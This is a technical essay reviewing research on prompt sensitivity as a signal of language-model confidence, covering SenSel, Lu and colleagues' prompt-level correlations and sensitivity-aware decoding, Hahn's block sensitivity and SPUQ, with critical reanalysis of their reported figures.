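The metric is the area under the F1-coverage curve, the F1 score averaged over levels of coverage, on a scale of 0 to 100. A filter scores higher if it ranks predictions well across the whole range, including at coverages too low for most uses. Abstaining at random would leave F1 roughly unchanged at every coverage, so the area would be close to the F1 score without abstention.

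The version of the study posted in 2022 lists that reference value, the F1 score without abstention, which averaged 54.9 for GPT-J with prototypical calibration. MaxProb's area was 57.9, and SenSel's with human-written instructions was 63.1. On AG News and the Yelp star ratings, MaxProb's area was slightly below the F1 score without abstention, so it did no better than abstaining at random and was a weak baseline for SenSel.

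### How much SenSel gains

The final version adds GPT-Neo and revises the figures for GPT-J. The table gives averages over the ten datasets, with prototypical calibration. The reordering experiments use prompts without an instruction, so they have a separate MaxProb baseline.

| Perturbation | Model | MaxProb | SenSel | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written instructions | GPT-J | 57.5 | 61.6 | +4.1 |
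| Human-written instructions | GPT-Neo | 50.1 | 55.1 | +5.0 |
| Automatic variants | GPT-J | 57.5 | 60.2 | +2.7 |
| Automatic variants | GPT-Neo | 50.1 | 51.3 | +1.2 |
| Reordered examples | GPT-J | 58.8 | 61.8 | +3.0 |
| Reordered examples | GPT-Neo | 51.3 | 52.7 | +1.4 |

Human-written instructions work best on both models, although they provide the fewest perturbed prompts. Seven instructions that people wrote independently are more useful than twenty made by deleting words or paraphrasing. Using fewer prompts also means fewer model runs per question, but someone has to write the instructions, whereas reordering needs no extra material.

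The gains from human-written instructions are well above the variation between example sets, which on GPT-Neo has a standard deviation of 1.4 points for MaxProb and 1.7 for SenSel. The gain from reordering on GPT-Neo is 1.4 points, which is less than the corresponding standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.3.

The results are less convincing with contextual calibration. SenSel with human-written instructions still gains 3.9 points on GPT-J. For GPT-Neo, Chen and colleagues report a gain of 0.8 points, but the averages in their table (47.6 for SenSel and 45.3 for MaxProb) differ by 2.3 points. Both figures are below SenSel's standard deviation of 3.0. With reordered examples on GPT-J, SenSel averages 60.0, entropy 59.4 and MaxProb 57.9, so entropy comes within 0.6 points of SenSel while using one call instead of 24.

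### Where SenSel loses

Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that SenSel "consistently outperforms" both baselines. This is true of the averages, but SenSel sometimes does worse than MaxProb on individual datasets. The table lists some of these cases.

| Model | Bias correction | Perturbation | Dataset | SenSel | MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Prototypical | Human-written instructions | WikiQA | 37.7 | 39.7 |
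| GPT-J | Prototypical | Automatic variants | Amazon reviews | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| GPT-J | Contextual | Reordered examples | DBPedia | 83.2 | 87.0 |
| GPT-Neo | Prototypical | Automatic variants | Amazon reviews | 74.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-Neo | Prototypical | Automatic variants | Film reviews | 82.9 | 86.1 |
| GPT-Neo | Prototypical | Reordered examples | AG News | 56.6 | 62.8 |
| GPT-Neo | Prototypical | Reordered examples | Film reviews | 62.7 | 69.7 |
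| GPT-Neo | Contextual | Human-written instructions | AG News | 52.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-Neo | Contextual | Human-written instructions | Film reviews | 61.0 | 64.2 |

The WikiQA results are consistent with the correlations. With human-written instructions, sensitivity on that dataset had no relationship to correctness on GPT-J, and SenSel loses two points. On GPT-Neo the correlation was −0.36, and SenSel gains 6.4 points, from 45.5 to 51.9. The film review result is harder to explain. With reordered examples on GPT-Neo, the correlation was weak but clearly negative, at −0.28, yet SenSel loses seven points. A negative correlation shows that the flip rate contains some information about correctness, but the label probability may contain more.

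DBPedia has a large influence on the averages. With reordered examples and prototypical calibration on GPT-J, SenSel scores 92.2 on DBPedia and MaxProb scores 76.7. This 15.5-point gain accounts for about half of the average gain over the ten datasets, and the average gain over the other nine is about 1.6 points. With contextual calibration instead, SenSel scores 3.8 points lower than MaxProb on DBPedia. MaxProb scores about ten points higher there with contextual calibration than with prototypical calibration, so much of SenSel's advantage on DBPedia may come from prototypical calibration working poorly with MaxProb.

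### Which tasks suit which filter

Chen and colleagues also asked whether the better filter depends on how sensitive the task is. Across datasets, they correlated each filter's gain over never abstaining with the dataset's average sensitivity. The correlation was −0.17 for MaxProb, which did better on tasks with low sensitivity, and +0.28 for SenSel with human-written instructions, which did better on tasks with high sensitivity. They attribute this to MaxProb's reliance on probabilities that are unstable when the prompt matters a lot. SenSel, however, has little to rank predictions by if every flip rate is near 0.

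The explanation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. With ten datasets, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 2022 version reports similar values, −0.13 and +0.29, and includes the figures used to calculate them. Removing DBPedia from those figures lowers SenSel's correlation from 0.29 to 0.08. A developer choosing between the filters would learn more from a small labelled test on the task itself than from the task's average sensitivity.

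### What a correlation of −0.39 buys

A simple calculation can give a developer a rough idea of how many wrong answers users will see, which areas under a curve do not measure. Suppose a model is right on 70% of inputs, and a yes/no flag marks 30% of its predictions as sensitive. Suppose also that the flag's correlation with correctness is −0.39, the average that Chen and colleagues found for human-written instructions.

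Let $a$ be the accuracy, $q$ the share of flagged predictions and $r$ the size of the correlation without its sign. The covariance between the flag and correctness then has the size

$$c = r\sqrt{a(1-a)}\sqrt{q(1-q)} = 0.39 \times 0.458 \times 0.458 = 0.082.$$

Dividing the covariance by the size of each group shows how far that group's accuracy is from the overall figure:

$$\text{accuracy on the rest} = a + \frac{c}{1-q} = 0.70 + 0.117 = 0.82,$$

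$$\text{accuracy on the discarded} = a - \frac{c}{q} = 0.70 - 0.273 = 0.43.$$

Out of 1,000 questions, the system answers 700 and gets 572 right and 128 wrong. Of the 300 answers it discards, 172 are wrong and 128 are right. Users therefore see 128 wrong answers instead of 300, but only 572 right answers instead of 700. If an abstention scores zero and a right answer scores one point, the filter raises the total score when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 128/172, or about 0.74 points.

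On a task with two labels, the developer could instead switch all the discarded answers to the other label. Since 57% of them are wrong, this would make 172 of the 300 right. The system would then answer every question with an accuracy of 74%, which is below the filter's 82% but above the original 70%.

The same correlation gives quite different results at other starting accuracies and cut-offs.

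| Accuracy without a filter | Share discarded | Accuracy on the rest | Share of discarded answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10% | 76% | 16% |
| 70% | 30% | 82% | 43% |
| 70% | 50% | 88% | 52% |
| 90% | 10% | 94% | 55% |
| 90% | 30% | 98% | 72% |

When the model is already right 90% of the time, most of the discarded answers are right, even if the filter discards only one in ten. A filter of this quality is worth using only where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer. The table holds the correlation fixed to isolate the effect of accuracy, but in practice the correlation changes with the cut-off and the task. The measured correlation also uses the full flip rate, and reducing that rate to a yes/no flag usually loses some information.

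### The comparison that the experiment leaves out

SenSel differs from MaxProb in using label changes instead of probabilities and many prompts instead of one. The experiment changes both at once, so it can't show which produces the gain. Averaging the label probabilities over the same perturbed prompts and using the highest average as the confidence score would separate the two effects. This baseline needs exactly as many calls as SenSel, but the study doesn't include it.

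It could well be stronger than SenSel, because a flip rate doesn't measure how close each answer was. The table shows the probability of "positive" for two invented reviews under four instructions.

| | Original | Second | Third | Fourth | Flip rate | Average probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Review B | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.51 |

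SenSel gives both reviews the same score. Averaging the label probabilities gives them different scores, and "positive" is a much safer answer for Review A if those probabilities are informative. Averaging also produces a finely graded score, so a developer can choose almost any coverage. But it needs the label probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide, while the flip rate needs only the answers.

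The method was well known when Chen and colleagues designed their experiment. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, calls combining several prompts for one input "prompt ensembling" and describes a plain average of their probabilities as the most intuitive approach. *Zero-Label Prompt Selection* (2022) lists three ways to combine prompts: averaging the probabilities, averaging their logarithms, and taking a majority vote.

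These rules can disagree. Suppose there are two labels, and three prompts give the first one probabilities of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.01. The first label wins the vote and has the higher average probability, at 0.60. Averaging the logarithms selects the second label, because a near-zero probability under a single prompt greatly lowers a label's average. Label-bias correction matters especially when averaging logarithms, since one badly biased prompt could decide the outcome.

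Later work shows that ensembles of this kind improve the answers themselves. *Mind Your Format* (2024) averaged label probabilities over several templates (the fixed text around the examples and the test input) and picked the label with the highest average. For most models and prediction methods, accuracy on the sentiment dataset SST-2 peaked at four or five templates. SenSel's eight calls would be more than enough for an ensemble of that size. But the ensembles in that experiment answered every question, so the results don't show how well the averaged probability would work for deciding when to abstain.

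*Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze, 2023) estimates confidence in an answer from how much it agrees across diverse prompts, which is close to what SenSel does. On ten multiple-choice datasets, these scores were better calibrated than the log probability of the answer to a single prompt. The comparison has the same weakness as Chen and colleagues', since it compares many prompts with one. Better calibration also doesn't establish that agreement is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

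*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (2023) proposes varying both the examples and the prompt wording and combining the results, also to improve calibration. Replacing the examples would add a new source of variation to SenSel, because Chen and colleagues only reorder the examples within a prompt when they compute a flip rate.

Using several phrasings also helps outside text classification. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) studied models that control robots from images and written instructions. Combining the model's confidence over reworded instructions lowered calibration error on all three suites of tasks, and this held for three prompts for generating the rewordings. Adding more rewordings generally lowered the error further. The baseline again used only the original instruction.

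A fair test would fix the number of calls and compare different ways of using them. Nowak (2025), in *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs*, analyses a related problem, in which a fixed budget of $B = mn$ calls is split across $m$ prompts from a task, with $n$ calls each. For SenSel, the budget would be eight calls per question. One system would use them to compute a flip rate, another to average the label probabilities, and a third to take a majority vote, with the winning share as the confidence score. All three would use the same prompts and the same correction for label bias.

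At the strictest cut-off, a flip rate of 0, all eight answers agree, so SenSel and the majority vote would accept the same questions and return the same labels. They differ only at looser cut-offs, where the vote can replace an original answer that SenSel could only withhold or show unchanged. Averaging the probabilities could also rank the unanimous answers against each other, which neither SenSel nor the vote can do.

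## Comparing whole prompts instead of single predictions

SenSel works with a fixed prompt and selects which answers to withhold. In a study posted in 2023 and published in 2024, Lu and colleagues asked whether sensitivity can also help a developer choose the prompt. Measuring sensitivity requires no labels, so a developer could try ten prompts on unlabelled inputs and keep the one whose answers change least under perturbation.

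They found a correlation of −0.88 between average accuracy and average sensitivity, more than twice as strong as any average correlation Chen and colleagues found for single predictions. But a correlation between averages doesn't show that filtering single predictions by sensitivity works. It is also weaker evidence for choosing prompts than its size implies, because some of the prompts were unusually good or bad.

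### The experiment

The six models were GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), GPT-JT-6B, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of LLaMA2, and the 770-million- and 11-billion-parameter versions of Flan-T5. Four of the five main datasets test language understanding: CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical), SST2 (whether a film review is positive), and MultiNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another). The fifth, CSQA, has common-sense questions with five answer options. A smaller test used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems.

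All the prompts included worked examples. They differed in what surrounded each input.

| Prompt style | What it adds to the input |
|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing |
| Instruction | A question that lists the allowed labels |
| Plain with answer | The correct answer, stated outright |
| Formatted with answer | The correct answer and field names such as "SENTENCE" |
| Attributed | The instruction, with the input presented as something Bob said |
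| Chain-of-thought | The instruction, with step-by-step reasoning before the answer |
| Machine-written instruction | An instruction that a language model wrote |
| Generated knowledge | A relevant fact that a language model wrote, with the answer options |

Lu and colleagues tested chain-of-thought only on the three larger models, generated knowledge only on CSQA, and machine-written instructions only with GPT-3.5 on CoLA and RTE.

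They perturbed each input with a method from *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell, 2021), in which a language model replaces part of the text with a plausible alternative. The sensitivity of one prediction is the variation ratio over the original and edited inputs, and the sensitivity of the prompt is the mean of these values over all inputs.

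### What lies behind the correlation of −0.88

Each data point is one model with one prompt, averaged over the datasets. The prompts that contain the answer produce extreme points. A model that copies "The answer is 0" is right and stays right when the input changes, because the edits don't touch that line. With the formatted version of these prompts, GPT-JT's sensitivity on CSQA was 0%, compared with 49% for the instruction prompt. Lu and colleagues deliberately included these prompts as an extreme case, but nobody can use them in practice.

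On GSM8K, the reported negative correlation depends almost entirely on prompts that supply the answer. LLaMA2-13B solved 6% of the problems with a basic prompt, 26% with chain-of-thought and 90% with the answer supplied. Its sensitivity was 0.62, 0.61 and 0.00 respectively, so chain-of-thought quadrupled accuracy but barely changed sensitivity. Flan-T5-11B's accuracy rose from 4% to 12% with chain-of-thought, and its sensitivity also rose slightly.

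The plain prompt is extreme in the other direction, with an average accuracy of 13% on MultiNLI, which has three labels, and 23% on RTE, which has two. Random guessing among the labels would do much better, so the models must often have produced something that was not a label. Flan-T5-11B gave a numbered label for only 639 of 1,000 MultiNLI inputs. Adding the instruction raised average accuracy and lowered sensitivity on all five datasets. On RTE, accuracy rose from 23% to 58% and sensitivity fell from 0.51 to 0.24.

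*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* argues that a missing instruction can cause both high sensitivity and low accuracy. Its multiple-choice experiments also show that sensitivity can change much more than average accuracy. Accuracy varied by 20 to 30 percentage points across minimal prompts and by only 2 to 3 across prompts with full instructions, but the average accuracy of the two groups differed by about 3 points.

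Differences between models also strengthen the correlation. In a separate comparison of five LLaMA models, average accuracy rose from 0.60 to 0.70 as sensitivity fell from 0.25 to 0.19, and ranking the models by accuracy gave the exact reverse of ranking them by sensitivity. Better models are both more accurate and more stable, but this doesn't help someone choose a prompt for a model they have already picked.

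The correlation of −0.88 also comes from answers that the models sampled at random from their most probable next tokens. When two labels have similar probabilities, sampling produces different answers even if the edit has no effect. With greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token, the correlation was −0.55, which is a better measure of the effect of the edits alone. Sensitivity then accounts for about 30% of the variance in average accuracy, down from 77%.

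### Why averages correlate more strongly than single predictions

Averaging removes most of the variation between individual inputs and keeps the differences between prompts. The invented example below has three prompts with 100 predictions each. For simplicity, each prediction is either stable or sensitive.

| Prompt | Right and stable | Right and sensitive | Wrong and stable | Wrong and sensitive | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on stable answers |
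|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Y | 49 | 21 | 21 | 9 | 70% | 70% |
| Z | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |

The share of sensitive predictions is 10% for X, 30% for Y and 50% for Z. Accuracy falls by 20 points each time this share rises by 20, so the correlation between the prompt averages is −1. Across all 300 predictions, however, the correlation between being sensitive and being right is only −0.13. Within any one prompt it is 0, so discarding the sensitive answers does not improve that prompt's accuracy.

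Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic demonstration of this problem in sociology. It used data from the 1930 US census. People born abroad were more often illiterate than people born in the United States, with a correlation of 0.118 across individuals. Across nine regions, however, the correlation between the share of foreign-born residents and the share of illiterate residents was −0.619. It was negative because immigrants tended to live in regions where illiteracy was low.

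Robinson also gives an equation that connects the two levels. Rearranged and applied to prompts, it is

$$r = \eta_S\,\eta_C\, r_{\text{averages}} + \sqrt{1-\eta_S^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_C^2}\; r_{\text{within}}.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation over all single predictions, and $r_{\text{within}}$ is the correlation among predictions from the same prompt. $\eta_S^2$ and $\eta_C^2$ are the shares of the variance in sensitivity and correctness that come from differences between prompts. In the example both shares are 0.127 and $r_{\text{within}}$ is 0, so $r$ is 0.127 × (−1), or about −0.13.

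A system that uses one prompt depends on $r_{\text{within}}$ alone. Lu and colleagues don't report it, and their correlation between averages is compatible with a value that is strongly negative, zero or even positive. Evidence that a filter can work therefore has to come from single predictions, as in the study by Chen and colleagues.

### Choosing between two reasonable prompts

A correlation between averages could still help in choosing prompts. A fair test is whether the less sensitive of two usable prompts is also the more accurate one for the same model. Lu and colleagues publish eleven comparisons between the instruction prompt and an alternative that can be used for this test. Each pair in the table lists the instruction prompt's number first.

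| Alternative | Model and data | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Is the less sensitive prompt more accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | GPT-3.5, several tasks | 0.755, 0.776 | 0.190, 0.264 | No |
| Chain-of-thought | LLaMA2-13B, several tasks | 0.564, 0.618 | 0.256, 0.294 | No |
| Chain-of-thought | Flan-T5-11B, several tasks | 0.813, 0.794 | 0.233, 0.251 | Yes |
| Generated knowledge | GPT-3.5, CSQA | 0.800, 0.746 | 0.313, 0.198 | No |
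| Generated knowledge | GPT-JT-6B, CSQA | 0.241, 0.320 | 0.491, 0.483 | Yes |
| Generated knowledge | LLaMA2-13B, CSQA | 0.609, 0.611 | 0.326, 0.251 | Yes |
| Generated knowledge | LLaMA2-7B, CSQA | 0.528, 0.546 | 0.365, 0.280 | Yes |
| Generated knowledge | Flan-T5-11B, CSQA | 0.806, 0.770 | 0.344, 0.249 | No |
| Generated knowledge | Flan-T5-770M, CSQA | 0.261, 0.760 | 0.235, 0.314 | No |
| Machine-written instruction | GPT-3.5, CoLA | 0.824, 0.822 | 0.183, 0.196 | Yes |
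| Machine-written instruction | GPT-3.5, RTE | 0.693, 0.751 | 0.138, 0.160 | No |

Choosing the less sensitive prompt would have been right five times out of eleven. With Flan-T5-770M, it would have meant choosing the instruction prompt, which was 50 points worse. Some of the differences are tiny and eleven comparisons are few, but I see no sign here that sensitivity can rank usable prompts.

Chain-of-thought raised average accuracy slightly, from 0.711 to 0.729, and average sensitivity from 0.226 to 0.270. Sensitivity may have risen because the models sampled the reasoning as well as the answer, which added random choices that could change the result. In theory, reasoning need not make answers less stable. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves under simplifying assumptions that longer reasoning tolerates larger changes to the input, although even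 infinitely long reasoning can't remove their effect.

Accuracy and stability also improved by different amounts in a test on a newer model. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on questions edited with typos, deleted common words and extra spaces. Chain-of-thought made the model more accurate, but the edits still reduced its accuracy by 2.38 percentage points, compared with 2.79 without chain-of-thought.

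Generated knowledge shows the opposite pattern on GPT-3.5, where both sensitivity and accuracy fell. The edits change the question but not the added fact, so if the fact points to one of the options, the model can keep choosing that option however the question is edited. A misleading fact would then produce a stable error. Across all six models, average accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.63 (the paper's printed averages differ slightly), but almost all of the gain came from Flan-T5-770M. Without that model, average accuracy stayed at 0.60 while sensitivity fell from 0.37 to 0.29.

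Other methods for choosing a prompt without labels avoid rewarding stability alone. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Prompt Engineering Without Ground Truth Labels*, Sorensen, Robinson and colleagues (2022) choose the prompt with the highest mutual information between inputs and outputs, which measures how much the output reveals about the input. A prompt that always produces the same label has a perfect sensitivity of 0, but its mutual information is also 0, so this method would reject it. On the largest model they tested, the method closed 90% of the gap between the average prompt and the best one. *Zero-Label Prompt Selection* instead combines the predictions of many prompts and picks the prompt that agrees most often with the combined predictions.

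On some tasks, the choice of prompt no longer matters much. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), frontier models scored 97–99% on a law school admission test whether they were given no special prompt, an expert persona or a fixed answer format.

### Edits that change the right answer

Hahn and colleagues developed their method to measure the complexity of a task, and in their theory a good classifier should often be sensitive. The theory starts with functions that take a string of bits and return one bit. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that change the output when flipped one at a time. A function that copies the first bit has a sensitivity of 1. Parity, which checks whether the number of ones is odd, has the highest possible sensitivity, because flipping any bit changes the result.

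For text, they replace flipped bits with plausible rewrites. Let $f(x)$ be the label of input $x$ on a scale from −1 to 1. They divide the input into separate parts $P_1, \ldots, P_k$, measure how much the label varies when only one part changes, and add up these variances for the division that gives the largest total:

$$bs(f,x) = \max_{P_1,\ldots,P_k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{Var}\big(f(X) \mid X \text{ agrees with } x \text{ outside } P_i\big).$$

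This "block sensitivity" is roughly the number of separate places where an edit could change the label. In the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the language model XLNet replaced "gorgeous" only with words that kept the review positive, so the variance for that word was 0. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", it replaced "funny" with both positive and negative words, such as "honest" and "bleak", and the variance was 0.58. A classifier that changes its label for the "bleak" version is correct.

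They also found that simple classifiers do worse on inputs with high sensitivity. On SST2 this was true even of RoBERTa, a much stronger model. Sensitive reviews tended to mix positive and negative phrases, which gives some support to the typicality explanation that Chen and colleagues proposed but didn't test. The support is indirect because these results come from editing the inputs of models trained for the task, not from giving a general model new instructions.

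Lu and colleagues also count correct changes of answer as sensitivity, so a good model can look worse than a poor one. If a fifth of the edits on a two-label task reverse the correct label, a perfect classifier changes its answer on a fifth of the edited inputs, while a model that ignores the input never changes its answer. A filter that withheld the perfect classifier's sensitive answers would discard only correct ones. This problem is most obvious on GSM8K, where changing one number in a question usually changes the answer.

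Low sensitivity can also result from a poor model. When Hahn and colleagues trained a small neural network on RTE, its accuracy was no better than chance and its sensitivity was low for every input, although RTE was among the most sensitive tasks in their study.

Some edits produce text that has no right answer. People who checked samples for Hahn and colleagues said that 11% to 18% of them made no sense. Lu and colleagues inspected 223 edits from CSQA and classed 44 as noisy. In one, a question about what animals do when an enemy approaches had become "What is an enemy of HTML?", with the answer options unchanged. Lu and colleagues argue that the noise does no harm because every prompt is tested on the same edited data. Using the same data makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the bias, because a prompt that makes the model rely more on the input will also make its output change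 more when an edit changes the meaning.

Romanou and colleagues avoid most of this problem by using edits that shouldn't change the answer, such as typos, extra spaces and paraphrases. In their checks, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. They then split the variance in correctness into a part that comes from some questions being harder than others and a part that comes from the same question being answered correctly in one version and wrongly in another:

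$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(E_P[Y \mid D]\big) + E_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y \mid D)\big],$$

where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $D$ is the question and $P$ is the version of the prompt. The second part made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

The part of the variance that comes from the wording is the quantity $m$ from the earlier derivation for two labels, the average of $p(1-p)$, so it also determines how useful a filter can be. If a model is right 90% of the time and a quarter of the variance comes from the wording, $m$ is 0.25 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.0225. A right answer then becomes wrong under another wording 2.5% of the time, and a wrong answer becomes right 22.5% of the time. The calculation treats the original wording as no better than the others, which is only roughly true when the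 edits include typos. Still, it suggests that sensitivity helps predict whether a single answer from a frontier model is correct, and that many of these models' errors are fairly stable.

### The gradient-based explanation

Lu and colleagues suggest that a good prompt lowers sensitivity by making the output depend less on the input and more on the surrounding text. They measured this with saliency scores. The saliency of a token is the size of the gradient of the output score with respect to that token, which indicates how strongly the output would respond to a very small change in the token's internal representation:

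$$S(x_i) = \lVert \nabla_{x_i} M(y \mid x) \rVert_1,$$

where $M(y \mid x)$ is the model's score for output $y$. They averaged the scores separately over the input tokens, which the edits can change, and the prompt tokens, which stay fixed.

On GPT-JT, prompt tokens had higher average saliency than input tokens on every dataset. Sensitivity tended to be lower where this gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.76. However, five of the fifteen data points come from the prompt that states the answer. Without them, the correlation is −0.57 and is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.08).

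Comparing prompts on the same dataset gives even less support for a link between the gap and sensitivity. The attributed prompt had a smaller gap than the instruction prompt on all five datasets, so it should have been more sensitive each time. It was slightly more sensitive on CSQA and SST2 but slightly less on CoLA, MultiNLI and RTE. All the differences in sensitivity were below two percentage points, so the gap explains little about why one realistic prompt is more stable than another.

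Gradients also don't account for the size of the edit, which the bound in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* includes as the distance between hidden states. In one of its experiments, typos moved the hidden states furthest, followed by formatting errors and then paraphrases. Replacing a whole phrase can change the input so much that a gradient at the original input poorly predicts the effect.

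### Sensitivity-aware decoding

Lu and colleagues also used sensitivity to change the answers themselves. Their method, sensitivity-aware decoding, adds a penalty for instability to greedy decoding:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \big[\alpha P(y \mid x) - (1-\alpha)\, s_y\big].$$

$P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of candidate $y$, $s_y$ is the variance of its raw score over edited versions of the input, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Their formula omits the subscript on $s$, but the penalty has to differ between candidates, because subtracting the same number from all of them would never change the choice.

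Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.55 and a variance of 0.30, and "negative" has a probability of 0.45 and a variance of 0.05. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, "positive" scores higher, at 0.465 against 0.400. With $\alpha$ at 0.7, "negative" scores higher, at 0.300 against 0.295. Unlike SenSel, the method answers every question, but a developer has to find a good value of $\alpha$, which normally requires labelled data.

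The experiment covered five models, five datasets and three prompts, for 75 comparisons with greedy decoding. For each one, Lu and colleagues tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the highest accuracy, which favours their method. Even so, the method did better in only 25, tied in 6 and did worse in 44. The average change in accuracy was 0.03 percentage points.

The method did worst where the model was already accurate. In all 13 cases where greedy decoding was right more than 80% of the time, the penalty lowered accuracy, once by more than ten points. Of the 25 improvements, 16 came where greedy decoding did worse than random guessing among the allowed labels. The largest improvement raised LLaMA2-13B from 37.6% to 53.1% on RTE, where guessing would give about 50%.

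Lu and colleagues emphasise that the method works better with the plain prompt, which they see as representative of hard problems with few clues. With that prompt it won 11 comparisons, lost 11 and tied 3. But the plain prompt is hard mainly because it leaves out the question and the list of labels, which a developer can add. Adding them improved average accuracy by 35 points on RTE and 40 on SST2. The fuller prompt needs one call per question, while sensitivity-aware decoding needs five.

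## Rewording questions to score confidence in free-form answers

The flip rate suits classification because two labels either match or differ. Free-form answers are harder to compare because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "1848" and "It was signed in 1848". Counting every difference in wording as a flip would make a consistent model look unstable, so measuring sensitivity on these answers requires a way to score how closely they agree in meaning.

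*SPUQ* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", introduced a confidence score of this kind. In its main form, the score uses only the text of the answers, so it also works on commercial models that don't provide probabilities. It halved the calibration error in the paper's experiments, but in an independent test in 2026 it ranked answers only about as well as methods that need less computation.

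### How SPUQ scores an answer

The system takes four steps:

1. Ask the original question and keep the answer.
2. Create $k$ altered versions of the input by changing the prompt, the temperature or both.
3. Ask each altered version once.
4. Measure how closely each new answer agrees with the original one, and average the results, giving more weight to versions that stay close to the original question.

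Gao and colleagues tried three ways to change the prompt. The first is paraphrasing, where a single call to ChatGPT produces all $k$ rewordings. The second adds dummy tokens, such as line breaks, ellipses or extra question marks, before or after the question. The third replaces the system message, the background instruction that a chat model receives, for example by changing "You are a helpful assistant" to "You are a friendly assistant". They either changed the temperature to one new value throughout or drew a random value for each version.

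With $x_0$ and $y_0$ for the original question and answer, and $x_i$ and $y_i$ for the altered ones, the confidence score is

$$c = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0, y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}, \qquad w_i = s(x_0, x_i),$$

where $s$ measures the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. For yes/no questions, the similarity of two answers is 1 if they match and 0 if they differ. With equal weights, the score is then one minus the flip rate, so SPUQ extends SenSel's score to answers that agree only in part.

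Suppose four rewordings have similarities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to the original question, and only the first two produce the original answer. Weighting each rewording by its similarity gives a score of 1.8/3.0, or 0.60, while equal weights would give 0.50. The weights reduce the influence of a paraphrase that strays from the question. But they also give more weight to the mildest rewordings, which are the least likely to expose an unstable answer.

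Gao and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" The right answer is yes, but GPT-3 answered "No" with a likelihood of 92%. At that likelihood, asking the question five times would give five "No" answers about two-thirds of the time. Four paraphrases produced "Yes" twice, with likelihoods of 83% and 94%, and "No" twice, with likelihoods of 97% and 95%. The SPUQ score is therefore 0.50, low enough to reject the answer under most cut-offs.

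A majority vote over the five prompts would still give the wrong answer, because "No" wins three to two. Averaging the probabilities would also select "No", but with a confidence of only about 61%, assuming each prompt's remaining probability goes to the other answer. The example is good evidence for using several wordings, but it doesn't show that counting agreements is better than averaging probabilities. The SenSel experiment didn't make that comparison either.

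SPUQ's second way to combine the results is to average the model's confidence in each of its answers, regardless of whether the answers agree. The confidence can be a likelihood or a number that the model generates as text. For the Jay-Z question, the five likelihoods average 92%, which does not reflect the conflict between "Yes" and "No". Still, neither method was clearly better across all the tests.

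### The calibration results

The main experiments used GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of PaLM 2 on four question sets, two with yes/no questions and two with free-form answers. The baselines were the likelihood of the answer (available only for GPT-3), the model's stated confidence, and agreement among repeated answers to the unchanged prompt.

SPUQ had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in most cases. It reduced ECE by 50% on average, and by 30% to 70% depending on the model and dataset. The reduction was similar on a summarisation task, where ECE fell from 0.393 with repeated sampling to 0.214 with SPUQ for GPT-3, and from 0.406 to 0.209 for ChatGPT.

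The correlation between confidence and accuracy rose with the number of altered prompts and levelled off at about five. Paraphrasing gave the lowest ECE in more than half of the comparisons with dummy tokens and system messages, which leave the question unchanged.

Raising the temperature by a fixed amount also lowered ECE, while random temperatures did not help. This makes the main result harder to interpret, because the baseline repeated the question at the original temperature. Gao and colleagues report that both the temperature and the wording contributed significantly. To isolate the effect of the wording, they would have needed a baseline that repeated the original question at the higher temperature.

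The best of the three similarity measures was ROUGE-L, which scores the words that two texts share in the same order. It's a crude measure of agreement. "The treaty was signed in 1848" and "The treaty was signed in 1948" contradict each other but score 0.83 because they share five of their six words. "1848" and "It was signed in 1848" agree but score only 0.33.

A developer also needs some labelled data to choose among these options. Gao and colleagues chose by ECE on 30 random examples and repeated this with five different samples. The resulting ECE varied by about 10% of its mean, which is small compared with the improvement.

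### Why a lower calibration error may not improve a filter

As in the example with ten invented predictions, ECE can fall without any change in how a score ranks answers. Higher temperatures may have helped SPUQ partly in this way. They make answers vary more, which lowers an overconfident score even if agreement falls equally for right and wrong answers.

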